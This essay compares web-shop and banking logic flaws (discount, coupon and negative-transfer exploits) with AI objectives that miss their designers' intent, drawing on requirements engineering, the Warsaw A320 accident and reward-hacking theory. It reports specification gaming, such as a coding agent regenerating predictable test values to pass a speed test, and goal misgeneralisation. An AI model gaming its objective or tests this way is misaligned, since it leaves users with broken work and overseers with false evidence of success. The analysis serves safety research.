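# Business logic vulnerabilities as evidence about specifications that fail to capture intent

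## What a business logic vulnerability is and why it bears on AI objectives

A business logic vulnerability, or logic flaw, is a software flaw that lets someone use a system's legitimate functions to get a result its owners did not mean to allow. Most research on logic flaws concerns web applications such as online shops, whose functions set prices, move money or grant access. An ordinary customer can often exploit a logic flaw by pressing the shop's buttons in an order nobody planned for. People who build AI systems face a related problem because they also have to specify what they want, and a system can satisfy the specification without doing what they wanted.

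Discounts are a common source of logic flaws. PortSwigger's *Examples of business logic vulnerabilities*, a guide from a maker of web security testing tools, describes a shop that takes 10% off orders over $1000 and does not check the order again afterwards. For a simpler example, suppose a shop gives 20 off any order over 100, and a customer does the following.

| Step | Goods in basket | Discount | Amount due |
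|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the basket | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Claims the discount | 110 | 20 | 90 |
| Removes an item worth 60 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The customer pays 30 for goods worth 50, even though every rule ran as coded. The total met the 100 threshold when the customer claimed the discount, so the software took off 20. When the customer later returned an item, the software took off its price, as it would for anyone who changed their mind about a purchase.

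### Intent, requirement, specification and code

The shop's intent is what its owners want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here they presumably want to get people to buy more than they otherwise would. A requirement states what should be true in the world once the system is running, in this case that only customers who buy more than 100 worth of goods get 20 off. A specification describes how the system itself must behave, precisely enough to build or test against. This shop's specification might be that when a customer claims the discount, the system subtracts 20 from the amount due if the basket total exceeds 100. The code is the version of the specification that the machine runs.

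The specification relies on a domain assumption, which is a belief about the world outside the system. It assumes that customers end up buying the same basket that earned the discount. The specification satisfies the requirement as long as shoppers do this, but the customer in the table did not.

If the specification did read like that, the programmer made no mistake, and the loss of 20 is a specification failure, a harm that occurs even though the system does what its specification requires. If the specification had also required the programmer to recheck the total whenever the basket changes, and the programmer forgot, the same loss would come from an implementation error, a departure of the code from its specification. The customer would see the same screens and pay the same 30 in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart without seeing the specification. PortSwigger's account, in which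 the business logic "fails to check" for a changed order, fits either case.

Engineers have long distinguished between a system that departs from its specification and one that follows a specification that describes its intended function badly. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a system's function as what people intend it to do, and counts both cases as service failures. Intent is therefore the final measure of correctness, and the specification itself can be wrong.

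In another of PortSwigger's examples, a bank's code approves a transfer if the amount is no larger than the sender's balance. An attacker asks to send minus $1000. That is less than the attacker's balance, so the check passes and $1000 moves from the victim's account to the attacker's. A programmer who exactly followed the rule "Block any transfer larger than the sender's balance" would have left this hole, because the rule relies on a domain assumption too obvious to state, that people send positive amounts. PortSwigger counts flawed assumptions about user behaviour among the most common root causes of logic flaws, though it gives no figures.

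### Why nobody can recognise a logic flaw from the code alone

Many security flaws are flaws in any program, whatever its purpose. One example is a memory error, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted storage. Another is an injection vulnerability, which lets an attacker type text that the database then runs as part of a command. *Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Felmetsger, Cavedon and colleagues, 2010) explains why researchers had concentrated on injection and similar flaws. They can be found by listing the functions that read outside input, those that perform sensitive operations and those that check data, then searching a program for any path from input to operation that skips the check. This method does not depend on what the program is for, so a tool built on it works on thousands of programs.

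The discount flaw has no such description. There is nothing wrong with software taking 20 off a bill of 50, and another shop might let customers keep the discount after removing an item, as a courtesy. MITRE's *Business Logic Errors*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the category as issues that require domain knowledge or "business rules" to distinguish from legitimate behaviour.

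Felmetsger and colleagues found that requirements documents for web applications are almost never available to check the program against, so they built a tool, Waler, that infers rules from the application itself. It records patterns during normal use, for instance that free shipping appears only when the basket holds more than five items, and then searches for paths through the code that break them. Many of the patterns are coincidences, so Waler generally keeps one only if the programmer enforced it somewhere with an explicit check (it also accepts certain equalities between a user's session and the database). Such a tool might well catch the discount flaw, since the shop's code compares the total with 100 in one place and not in another. It would have much less evidence to use if the rule appeared nowhere in the code, and the intentions that matter most for specification failure may be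 the ones nobody wrote down.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, offers a rule of thumb for identifying business logic vulnerabilities. According to its *Business logic vulnerability*, a flaw may be a logic problem "if you need to truly understand the business to understand the vulnerability". Handing over a product before verifying the payment passes this test, because some businesses deliver first and bill later. Letting transactions above $2000 through without human review also passes. Guessing passwords by brute force and locking an auction rival out of an account by triggering its security limits do not pass, because anyone can see what is wrong with them. OWASP complains that testers too often use the label for whatever their scanners cannot find.

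A test oracle is a rule or procedure for deciding whether an observed behaviour is right or wrong. A program can serve as the oracle for a memory error, but the oracle for a logic flaw is usually a person. OWASP's *Testing for business logic*, part of an older testing guide, tells outside testers to use common sense and ask the business which operations the application should allow.

OWASP's rule of thumb cannot distinguish a specification failure from an implementation error, because it considers what an observer must know to recognise a flaw and not where the flaw came from. Felmetsger and colleagues introduce logic vulnerabilities with the example of a shop whose coupons are good for one use. What they call an error in the implementation lets an attacker apply a coupon repeatedly until the price reaches zero. This flaw meets OWASP's test because recognising it requires knowing the shop's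 policy, even though the policy was clear and the code failed to follow it.

### How the same gap opens in AI

An AI objective is what an AI system is trained or told to achieve. It can be a mathematical reward, a suite of tests, an instruction in plain English or a written code of conduct. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains the mathematical kind. The designer writes a formula that scores the system's behaviour, and training adjusts the numbers inside the system to improve the score. The formula nearly always simplifies what the designer wants. Someone who wants a robot to move a mug quickly without breaking anything might write a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and deducts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. Rudner and Toner call the designer's full wish the ideal specification, the formula the design specification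 and the system's actual behaviour the revealed specification. In the shop, these are the owners' intent, the discount rule and the bill for 30.

The gap between an objective and the intent behind it can do damage even when nobody exploits it. Rudner and Toner describe a tool for rating job applicants that Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had already hired. Amazon wanted the tool to give strong candidates high ratings, but the objective it had in effect set was to give high ratings to candidates who resembled past hires. The tool marked down résumés that contained words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and engineers noticed the problem after several months.

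AI agents that write software now often work from an instruction and a set of tests instead of a formula, and these too can fail to capture what was intended. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) cite an agent that had to speed up a data store and did so by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them. They attribute this to two faults: the requirements did not state that the store must keep whatever its users put in, which hardly anyone would think to write down, and the test data were predictable in a way that real data are not. The discount flaw likewise combines a missing rule (recheck the total) with a false assumption (shoppers keep what they put in the basket). AI researchers call such behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as satisfying the literal specification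 of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

### Who drew the comparison

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering concerned with finding out and stating what a system should do. Writing from that field, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) argued in *Superintelligence Safety* that an imprecise goal for a very powerful AI is a requirements problem. They added that to their knowledge nobody had yet pointed this out, and they kept that remark when a journal published the paper in 2023.

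In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security writer Bruce Schneier approaches the comparison from the attacker's side. He defines a hack as something a system allows although it is "unintended and unanticipated by its designers". A hacker follows the rules but subverts their purpose, and the rules need not be software. Schneier's main example is the tax code. A typo in the US tax law of 2017 classed military death benefits as earned income, which left bereaved families with unexpected bills of $10,000 or more. He calls this a bug but not a vulnerability, because no one could use it to pay less tax. He counts arrangements that shift profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to low-tax countries as vulnerabilities, because someone can gain from finding them. Reward hacking also fits his definition of a hack, with the AI as the hacker, because the AI reaches its goal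 in a way its designers neither wanted nor intended.

Schneier also argues that we should expect the gap everywhere, because people never state a goal completely. Someone who asks a colleague for coffee does not add that it should be brewed, fresh and not taken from a stranger. This does little harm between people, because the listener fills in the rest from context and goodwill.

Researchers were still developing the comparison in 2026. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) treats each failure of a machine-learning system as evidence that its requirements, its domain assumptions or its specification need repair. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) observe that AI systems can get better at the goals people give them without getting better at what people want. They propose replacing the single training objective with a collection of specific requirements, and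 ask when success on these carries over to requirements the system has not encountered. Their method takes the collection as given, and they leave open the problem of choosing requirements that faithfully capture what people want, which requirements engineers have always faced.

### Two questions about the record

To learn from logic flaws how to write objectives for AI, we need to know how many of them are specification failures. Calling something a logic flaw does not settle this, as the coupon example shows, and investigators cannot always look up the answer. Where no specification survives, they have to guess what the developers had agreed, and after a loss any missing check can look like either a programming slip or an oversight in the plan. If most logic flaws are implementation errors, they mainly show that programmers should test more thoroughly against rules they already have. If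 many are specification failures, flawless programming would not have prevented those, and they are direct evidence of what people leave out when they write down what they want.

It is also unclear whether what holds for software and human attackers holds for trained AI systems. The comparison may understate the risk in one respect. The discount flaw costs the shop money only once a customer stumbles on it or goes looking for it, whereas training tries many behaviours and reinforces those that score well, so the search for loopholes is part of making the system. Schneier thinks a hack that an AI finds inadvertently is more dangerous than one somebody asks it to find, because nobody may ever learn of it.

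In another respect the comparison may be too harsh, because an AI agent can at least sometimes consider what an instruction is for, while the shop's code cannot consider what the discount is for. Schneier's view that AI systems would lack the context to do this is out of date. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University, argues that an agent should treat a user's instruction as a clue to what the user needs, and introduces a set of software and research tasks to measure how well agents do this. If they do it well, an incomplete instruction need not lead to harm.

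An agent that can work out what its user meant can also disregard it, which the shop example does not illustrate. Schneier recounts how Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to detect an emissions test and run cleanly only during it. Any engineer who did that knew what the test was for, so a fuller statement of its purpose would have told them nothing new. Trained systems can also depart from a sound objective without knowing what was intended. Google DeepMind (2022) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, and notes that this can happen even when the training specification was correct. Better specification can fix instructions that leave out what their writers meant, but it would not have stopped Volkswagen and does not by itself prevent goal misgeneralisation.

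## Theory: how a system can meet its specification and defeat its purpose

We can show that code is wrong by comparing it with its specification, but to show that the specification is wrong, we need something else to compare it with. Requirements engineers have a compact account of what that is, which Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave recalls that they had started working on formal methods, which describe software in mathematical notation, but felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they better understood some basic issues, including what it means to refine a requirement.

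### From the world to the machine

Their account depends on the grammatical mood of a statement. An indicative statement describes the world as it would be "without or in spite of the machine", in the definitions that the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes from the paper. An optative statement describes the world as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. Domain assumptions are indicative, while requirements and specifications are optative. The two moods are easy to confuse because the same words can express either. "Customers pay before they collect" might describe how a trade works or state a requirement that the software must enforce, and a programmer who reads it as a description will not write code to enforce it.

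One formula connects the three kinds of statement:

K, S ⊢ R

K is the set of domain assumptions, S the specification and R the requirements. The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows logically from the left. If K is true of the world and the machine behaves as S prescribes, R must hold. Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, calls such a derivation a satisfaction argument and adds that the statements must be consistent with each other. Consistency matters because anything follows from a contradiction. If K included the assumption that baskets never change during checkout, and S required the system to remove sold-out items during checkout, any requirement would follow, even one unrelated to checkout.

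S cannot repeat R, because the machine cannot observe or control most of what its owners care about. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) describes a specification as a restricted kind of requirement. It may mention only what the machine and its surroundings share, such as a button press, and constrain only what the machine controls. The machine must also be able to follow it without knowing the future.

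The last restriction applies to the shop's discount rule because nobody knows what a customer will buy when they claim the discount. The software can check only the current basket, so the shop has to rely on the assumption about shoppers to connect that basket to the final purchase.

Van Lamsweerde describes a standard pattern for requirements that depend on a condition the machine cannot monitor. The engineer picks a condition that the machine can monitor and assumes that the two occur together. His example is a car that should release its handbrake when the driver wants to drive off. No sensor detects what a driver wants, so the controller releases the brake when the engine speeds up. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning turns on, so on a hot day the brake could release when nobody wants to move.

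Jackson (1997) explains in *The meaning of requirements* that a specification tells programmers enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about its surroundings. This also hides K from them. The shop's code contains a comparison with 100, but not the belief about shoppers that made the comparison seem sufficient.

### Four places where the argument can break

The owners get what they want if R captures their intent, K is true, S and K together entail R, and the code does what S requires. Each of these conditions can fail while the other three hold.

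| What goes wrong | What could happen in the shop |
|---|---|
| R omits or misstates the intent | R requires a purchase of more than 100 but does not mention returns. A customer pays 90 for goods worth 110, then sends back 60 worth for a full refund. |
| K is false or stops being true | A customer claims the discount and then removes an item before paying. |
| S is too weak to secure R | S sets no limit on claims. A customer claims twice and pays 70 for goods worth 110. |
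| The code departs from S | S requires a total above 100, but the programmer also accepts exactly 100. |

Only the last row describes an implementation error. The other three describe specification failures. The customer in the top row gets 50 worth of goods for 30, as does the one who removes an item.

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, gives four checks that match the rows. Two are for verification, which means checking whether the program satisfies its specification and whether the specification satisfies the requirements if the stated assumptions hold. A computer could in principle do both, given precise enough documents. The other two are for validation, which means checking whether the engineers have found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the surroundings. Easterbrook considers these always subjective, because they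 compare a document with the world, and two people may disagree about what is true or what anyone wants. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, likewise finds that validation depends heavily on knowledge of the setting. Logic can therefore settle only the bottom two rows, and a proof that a real program matches its specification covers only the last.

K can stop being true without anyone changing the software. Easterbrook imagines a password system that protects a building as long as authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret. It might work well in an office and fail in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them.

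Van Lamsweerde distinguishes assumptions that rest on natural laws, assumptions that merely happen to hold, and expectations, which prescribe how people or devices should behave although the machine cannot make them do so. Many logic flaws rest on such expectations, for instance that people send positive amounts of money. An engineer worried about accidents can ask how often an expectation fails, but a low failure rate offers no protection against an attacker, who can make the expectation fail at will. Van Lamsweerde notes that security work has to extend the model of the world to include malicious participants, but leaves open how far to extend it.

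The boundaries between the top three rows depend on what people wrote down. If the shop's analysts had recorded "customers claim the discount once" as a fact about customers, a double claim would have shown that K was false. Because they recorded nothing, it shows that S was too weak. An investigator with no documents could argue for either conclusion.

Cases that the specification omits raise a harder problem. The University of Waterloo lecture slides *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It* distinguish bad behaviour that the requirements call for, because whoever wrote them misunderstood or misstated the situation, from unplanned behaviour in situations the requirements do not mention. If S does not mention double claims, a programmer who allows them and one who blocks them have both satisfied it. Calling the resulting loss a specification failure means only that S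 permitted it, and one could still fault the programmer for not asking about double claims.

In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson sees good reason to think that most failures have causes other than a program departing from a formal specification. The formula shows that such failures are possible but cannot show how common they are.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320, Lufthansa flight 2904, ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people aboard died. Jackson used the aircraft's braking logic as an example of a false domain assumption in a book of 1995, and it has since become a standard teaching case. Reverse thrust redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft and is extremely dangerous in the air, so the control system must block it during flight. Easterbrook sets out Jackson's version roughly as follows:

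- R: reverse thrust is available when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and at no other time.
- S: the system allows reverse thrust if and only if the wheel sensors send pulses.
- K1: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- K2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The derivation is valid because each "if and only if" lets the reader replace one condition with the next until S becomes R. But K2 is false. On a flooded runway, a tyre can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without turning properly. The aircraft is then moving on the runway, but the sensors send no pulses, so the system blocks reverse thrust, as S requires.

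The official accident report, transcribed by Peter Ladkin for the University of Bielefeld (1996), does not support this version. It gives a separate condition for each braking system.

| Braking system | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reverse thrust | The aircraft's weight compresses the shock absorbers on both main landing gears |
| Ground spoilers (wing panels that help slow the aircraft) | The same, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both main gears |
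| Wheel brakes, in their primary mode | Wheel speed on both main gears above 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

Wheel rotation therefore had nothing to do with reverse thrust. (The report is not wholly consistent about the wheel brakes. In its narrative they depend on a wheel speed of 72 knots, but its technical description excludes that condition.) A shock absorber needed a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress. Because of wind-shear warnings, the crew flew about 20 knots faster than usual, so the wings were still producing lift at touchdown. The crew also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. About four seconds later the pilot set the reverser levers to full, but nothing happened until the left gear was down. The left gear registered contact nine seconds after the right, at 1,525 metres, with 1,275 metres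 of runway left.

Aquaplaning still played a part. According to another analysis at the University of Bielefeld, high lift and a flooded runway kept the tyres from reaching the required speed, which delayed the wheel brakes. The low tyre speed would also explain why the spoilers did not deploy under their alternative condition. The analysis also attributes the delay in reverse thrust to aquaplaning, but according to the official description, only the shock absorbers could have caused it.

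In a corrected derivation, S is that the system allows reverse thrust if and only if both shock absorbers are compressed, and K is that both are compressed if and only if the aircraft is on the runway. Jackson's point still holds, because the new K was also false for nine seconds, at least if an aircraft rolling on one main gear is "on the runway". R does not define that phrase, though Zave and Jackson ask for a designation of every basic term, meaning an informal description of what it refers to in the world. If one gear on the ground is enough, K was false. If both gears must bear weight, K was true and R misstated the intent, because an aircraft rolling at 170 knots on one gear also needs to brake. The nine seconds therefore fit either of the top two rows of the table, depending on the definition.

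The code does not seem to have been at fault. According to O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, a section of a software engineering textbook, the inquiry showed that the braking software had worked as specified. The official report found the aircraft serviceable and noted that the crew could not override the block.

The inquiry mainly blamed the crew's decisions, not the specification. The crew landed too fast and too far down the runway, with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, when they could still have abandoned the landing. The inquiry treated the braking design and gaps in the operations manual as secondary factors that affected what the crew did. Van Lamsweerde writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from a wrong domain property. The case is good evidence that software can obey its specification and make an accident worse, but weaker evidence that a better specification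 would have prevented this one.

A better specification is not obvious. Requiring only one compressed shock absorber would have given the crew reverse thrust several seconds earlier, but it would also have made reverse thrust available to an aircraft that bounces on one gear and lifts off again. R requires that reverse thrust be available on the runway and unavailable elsewhere, and any sensor that sometimes errs forces a trade-off between the two. The formula K, S ⊢ R treats both parts as equally binding, so it provides no basis for choosing which to protect.

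### Preferences, and conclusions that new facts can overturn

Ivan Jureta, John Mylopoulos and Stéphane Faulkner revised the formula in *Revisiting the Core Ontology and Problem in Requirements Engineering* (2008) to make room for such choices. Kaindl and Ferdigg, who applied requirements engineering to AI safety, restate it in simplified form:

K, P |~ G, Q, A

Here K again stands for domain assumptions. The engineer has to find P, a set of plans that satisfy the goals G, the quality aims Q and the attitudes A. Q includes softgoals, which have no sharp threshold ("the aircraft should brake promptly"), and quality constraints, which do ("full reverse thrust within three seconds of touchdown"). A covers what the stakeholders regard as optional and what they prefer, such as late reverse thrust on the ground over any reverse thrust in the air.

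Kaindl and Ferdigg object that Jureta and colleagues take both the softgoals and the quality constraints as given. They argue that, in practice, working out the constraints from the softgoals is part of the job. A specification can easily diverge from intent at this step, because somebody has to choose a measurable substitute for "promptly", such as "within three seconds".

The new symbol |~ stands for defeasible consequence, a weaker link than strict logical entailment. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose an engineer's K includes the belief that both shock absorbers compress whenever the aircraft is on the runway, and the engineer learns of a landing in which one did not. Adding this fact makes K contradictory, so R still follows, as does every other statement. Under defeasible consequence, a new premise can remove a conclusion, as it does in everyday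 reasoning. Someone who knows it is Tuesday may conclude that the shop is open, then drop that conclusion on learning that this Tuesday is a public holiday.

Kaindl and Ferdigg consider strict entailment unrealistic in practice and welcome the change, but it gives up the guarantee in Zave and Jackson's formula that true assumptions and correct code are enough to secure R. Under the revised formula, engineers with true assumptions and sound reasoning can still fail because of an exception that nobody mentioned. The new symbol doesn't help them find such exceptions. Techniques such as obstacle analysis do this by searching systematically for conditions that would defeat a goal or an assumption.

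### AI safety as a requirements problem

Kaindl and Ferdigg take their main example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, that is told to make paperclips and converts the whole world into them. They read this as a failure to state a requirement precisely enough. They agree that writing the instruction in formal logic would remove the ambiguity, but argue that it would leave two problems unsolved.

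One problem is grounding. A logical formula may contain the predicate "is a paperclip", but something outside the formula has to determine which objects count as paperclips. The other is incompleteness, for which they see no general solution in requirements engineering. The Warsaw case illustrates both. An engineer could replace "on the runway" with a precise symbol and still not have decided whether one landing gear on the ground is enough. And if nobody had thought of the banked landing, it would have been missing from the specification in any notation.

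Formal notation helps with some omissions. Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, rewrote the flight manual's description of the brakes in a formal diagram language and reports that this helped identify ambiguities and incompleteness. Such a diagram can expose a combination of known conditions for which the manual gives no outcome, but it cannot supply a condition the manual omits entirely.

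Kaindl and Ferdigg (2020) add in their workshop paper, *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, that established safety engineering concentrates on functions that fail. A superintelligence could create hazards even if none of its functions fails, so they call for a new kind of safety requirement. Such hazards are older than they suggest, since the A320's blocking logic worked as designed and still delayed the braking.

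Their more distinctive argument is that G in the revised formula contains only the stakeholders' goals, not the system's own. That is enough for brakes, which have no goals. Some methods for designing software agents derive the agents' goals by breaking down the stakeholders' goals, and the two sets agree if the designers do this correctly. But the designers fix these goals in advance. Jureta and colleagues later extended the theory to systems that adapt while running by switching among configurations that each satisfy the requirements, but the only goals are still the stakeholders'. Neither theory covers an AI system that forms new goals as it runs. Kaindl and Ferdigg call for a formulation that includes both sets of goals and requires them to stay aligned, but they do not supply one.

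The gap matters for current AI agents as well as for superintelligence, because agents already break large tasks into intermediate goals of their own. Trained systems also make it harder to compare code with S. A reviewer can read an ordinary program alongside S, but nobody writes a trained system's behaviour line by line, so the claim that it will follow S in unfamiliar conditions is a prediction about the world, much like K. A system can therefore depart from a sound specification through goal misgeneralisation even if no programmer made a mistake.

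Kaindl and Ferdigg acknowledge that perfect requirements would not help against a malevolent system, which need not satisfy them. They therefore also consider how to build the system. They expect current methods to handle limits on what an AI can do, such as confinement or an automatic shutdown when it shows signs of dangerous activity. They think shaping its goals will be much harder and may require new theory.

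### When optimisation makes the assumption false

At Warsaw, the weather and the pilot's handling made the assumption false, and the braking software played no part in this. An AI system that optimises an objective can make its designers' assumptions false through its own behaviour. The designers choose something they can measure and assume that a higher score means more of what they want. This may be true in every case they have checked, but the optimiser moves to wherever the score is highest, even if the assumption fails there.

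In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describe the world by a list of attributes, all of which a person values, and give the system an objective that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. They prove that if the system keeps raising its score until it settles at a final state, that state uses up the resources and leaves every unmentioned attribute at its lowest possible level. This requires no hostility from the system, because whatever keeps an unmentioned attribute above its minimum could go towards the score instead.

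Suppose two goods, a and b, share a budget of 10. The person's true utility is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The objective includes only a.

| a (the objective) | b | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The budget starts with 6 spare units, so a can rise to 8 without reducing b. Up to that point the objective works, and someone who tested it only there would approve it. After that, each unit added to a reduces b by one. The score still rises, but true utility falls without limit as b approaches zero. The best use of the budget is 5 units of each, which gives a utility of 3.22.

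The theorem requires true utility to rise continuously with every attribute, and the objective to rise with each attribute it mentions and ignore the rest. To show that true utility can fall below any given level, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the unmentioned attributes can fall far enough. Finally, the feasible states that reach any given level of utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that gains in one attribute cannot make up for unlimited losses in another.

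Two changes to the example show why the conditions matter. If true utility were a + b, putting everything into a would raise it from 4 to 10, so leaving b out of the objective would do no harm. If utility stays logarithmic but something keeps b from falling below 1, the system stops at 9 and 1, which is worse than 8 and 2 but better than where it began. Any floor above about 0.42 would improve on the start. An incomplete objective is therefore most dangerous when the things it leaves out are irreplaceable and nothing else protects them.

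Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. In the first, the system holds every unmentioned attribute where it is, which in the example would stop it at 8 and 2. Its designers don't need to know which attributes matter, but they need a way to represent every attribute the system could affect. In the second, the person revises the objective as the system works, for instance by asking for more b once a reaches 8, to steer it towards 5 and 5. This works only if the system accepts corrections and moves slowly enough for the person to notice the change.

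The theorem does not apply to a system that stops short of fully optimising its objective, or that is guided by more than the objective it was given. If an agent can tell from context that its user cares about b and acts on this, it is no longer optimising a alone.

### Proxies that nobody can game

Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues ask in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) whether a simplified objective can ever be safe to optimise. They compare a proxy reward, which the system optimises, with the true reward, which its designers care about. They call a proxy unhackable if changing the system's policy, its rule for how to act in each situation, never raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

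Suppose a robot cleans one room a day. A clean kitchen is worth 3 to the owner, a clean hall 2 and a clean attic 0. The proxy scores the kitchen and hall equally, at 1 each, and the attic at 0. If the robot must pick one room and stick to it, nobody can game this proxy, because every switch that raises the proxy (from the attic to the kitchen or hall) also raises the true value. Now suppose the robot can choose at random.

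| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen on 80% of days, attic on 20% | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Hall every day | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A switch from the upper policy to the lower one raises the proxy and makes the owner worse off.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. When the system may use any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system does each thing, so if one plots the robot's policies as points on a plane, policies with equal true reward lie on parallel lines, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. If the two sets of lines cross, moving in some direction raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. But when the system can choose only from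 a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward always exist, so restricting what a system can do may make a rough objective safe.

However, a proxy is hackable if even one bad switch exists, no matter how small the loss or how unlikely training is to make that switch. A robot that fully maximises the cleaning proxy never visits the attic and always delivers a true reward of at least 2, which its owner might happily accept. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that losses can be unlimited, but only under their conditions on resources and utility. Neither result gives the probability that a particular AI system with a particular objective will do harm.

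### Incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have long worked with documents that cannot cover every case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies their experience to AI. Contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee everything, and writing down even what they do foresee takes time and money. Some terms would be useless because no court could check whether anyone had kept them. Designers of AI objectives face much the same obstacles. Economists also know a version of the two-goods problem, in which an employer can measure only part of a job. Strong bonuses for that part draw effort away from the rest, so a flat salary can work better.

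Contracts between people often work despite their gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker hired to carry boxes would walk round the vase, even though the contract does not mention vases. The worker knows that the employer would object and that a court would probably read a duty of reasonable care into the agreement. In the formula, the written contract is an S too weak to secure R, and law and custom supply what is missing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers need to write better objectives and also build systems that can draw on such norms as people do.

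The comparison has limits. Courts act after the event, and the threat of a lawsuit works on people because they have money and reputations to lose. Customs cover situations that a community has met before, so they help little when an AI system finds a strategy no person has tried. Filling gaps also does not stop a worker who, like Volkswagen's engineers, knows what was meant and disregards it. Language models learn a great deal about human norms from their training text, so they may often be able to tell that the vase matters, but that does not guarantee they will walk round it.

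## Classifications: the kinds of logic flaw and of requirements error

The formula K, S ⊢ R allows four kinds of failure, and anyone who investigates a real flaw has to decide which kind it was. Existing catalogues of flaws may not settle that question. Security researchers usually start from a running product, and their lists mostly describe what an attacker can do to it. Requirements engineers start from documents and the people who write them, so some of their lists also cover why a mistake happened.

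### MITRE's grouping

MITRE's catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), gives each kind of weakness a number, which people attach to the vulnerabilities they report. The entry on business logic errors, CWE-840, groups eight weaknesses.

| Number | Weakness | What could happen in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| 283 | Unverified ownership | Someone closes an account that is not theirs |
| 639 | Authorization bypass through user-controlled key | A customer changes the order number in a web address and sees a stranger's order |
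| 640 | Weak password recovery mechanism | The shop resets a password for anyone who knows the customer's birthday |
| 708 | Incorrect ownership assignment | A new gift card goes to the wrong account |
| 770 | Allocation of resources without limits | One visitor opens a million baskets and the server runs out of memory |
| 826 | Premature release of resource | The shop deletes a basket while the customer is paying |
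| 837 | Improper enforcement of a single, unique action | A customer uses a single-use coupon twice |
| 841 | Improper enforcement of behavioral workflow | A customer skips the payment page and goes straight to delivery |

MITRE prohibits labelling real vulnerabilities with CWE-840 itself, partly because people have often misused it. In the entry, last updated in October 2026, MITRE asks users to identify the mistake that led to the logic error and to consult the more specific weaknesses. It notes that many logic flaws are ordinary weaknesses in input validation, access control, numeric computation or the order of operations. The bank that accepts a transfer of minus $1000, for example, fails to validate its input.

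MITRE acknowledges that the classification of logic flaws is under-studied. Its catalogue covers business processes and sequences of behaviour less well than memory management, and specialists still debate whether logic flaws are a new concept or variations on known ones.

A 2025 advisory shows how loosely people use the label "business logic error". GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists the advisory as "FreeScout Has Business Logic Errors". FreeScout, a help desk program, did not properly check the input when someone created a user, so an attacker could set other fields in the new user's record. The advisory is classified as CWE-841, which covers improperly enforced workflows, but its summary does not mention a workflow.

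Even a flaw that clearly belongs under CWE-841 need not be a specification failure. CVE Find's *CWE-841 Detail* includes the example of a file server that let people list, fetch and store files before logging in. Its developers almost certainly knew that users should have to log in first.

The eight weaknesses also leave out much of what researchers call business logic. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for AI systems built from 132 real flaws whose security consequences depend on the particular application. These flaws carry 36 different CWE numbers, at least 28 of which are not among the eight.

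### OWASP's ten classes

OWASP has a separate project, the Top 10 for Business Logic Abuse, which published its first list in 2025. The project models software as a Turing machine, an idealised computer in which a head reads and writes symbols on a tape while the machine moves between states according to fixed rules. *OWASP Top 10 for Business Logic Abuse* (Novikov, 2025), a talk by one of the project's founders, matches the tape to data, the head to the means of accessing data, the states to workflows and the transitions to the steps between states. The discount flaw would be a faulty transition, because the order stays in the state "discount granted" after the basket changes.

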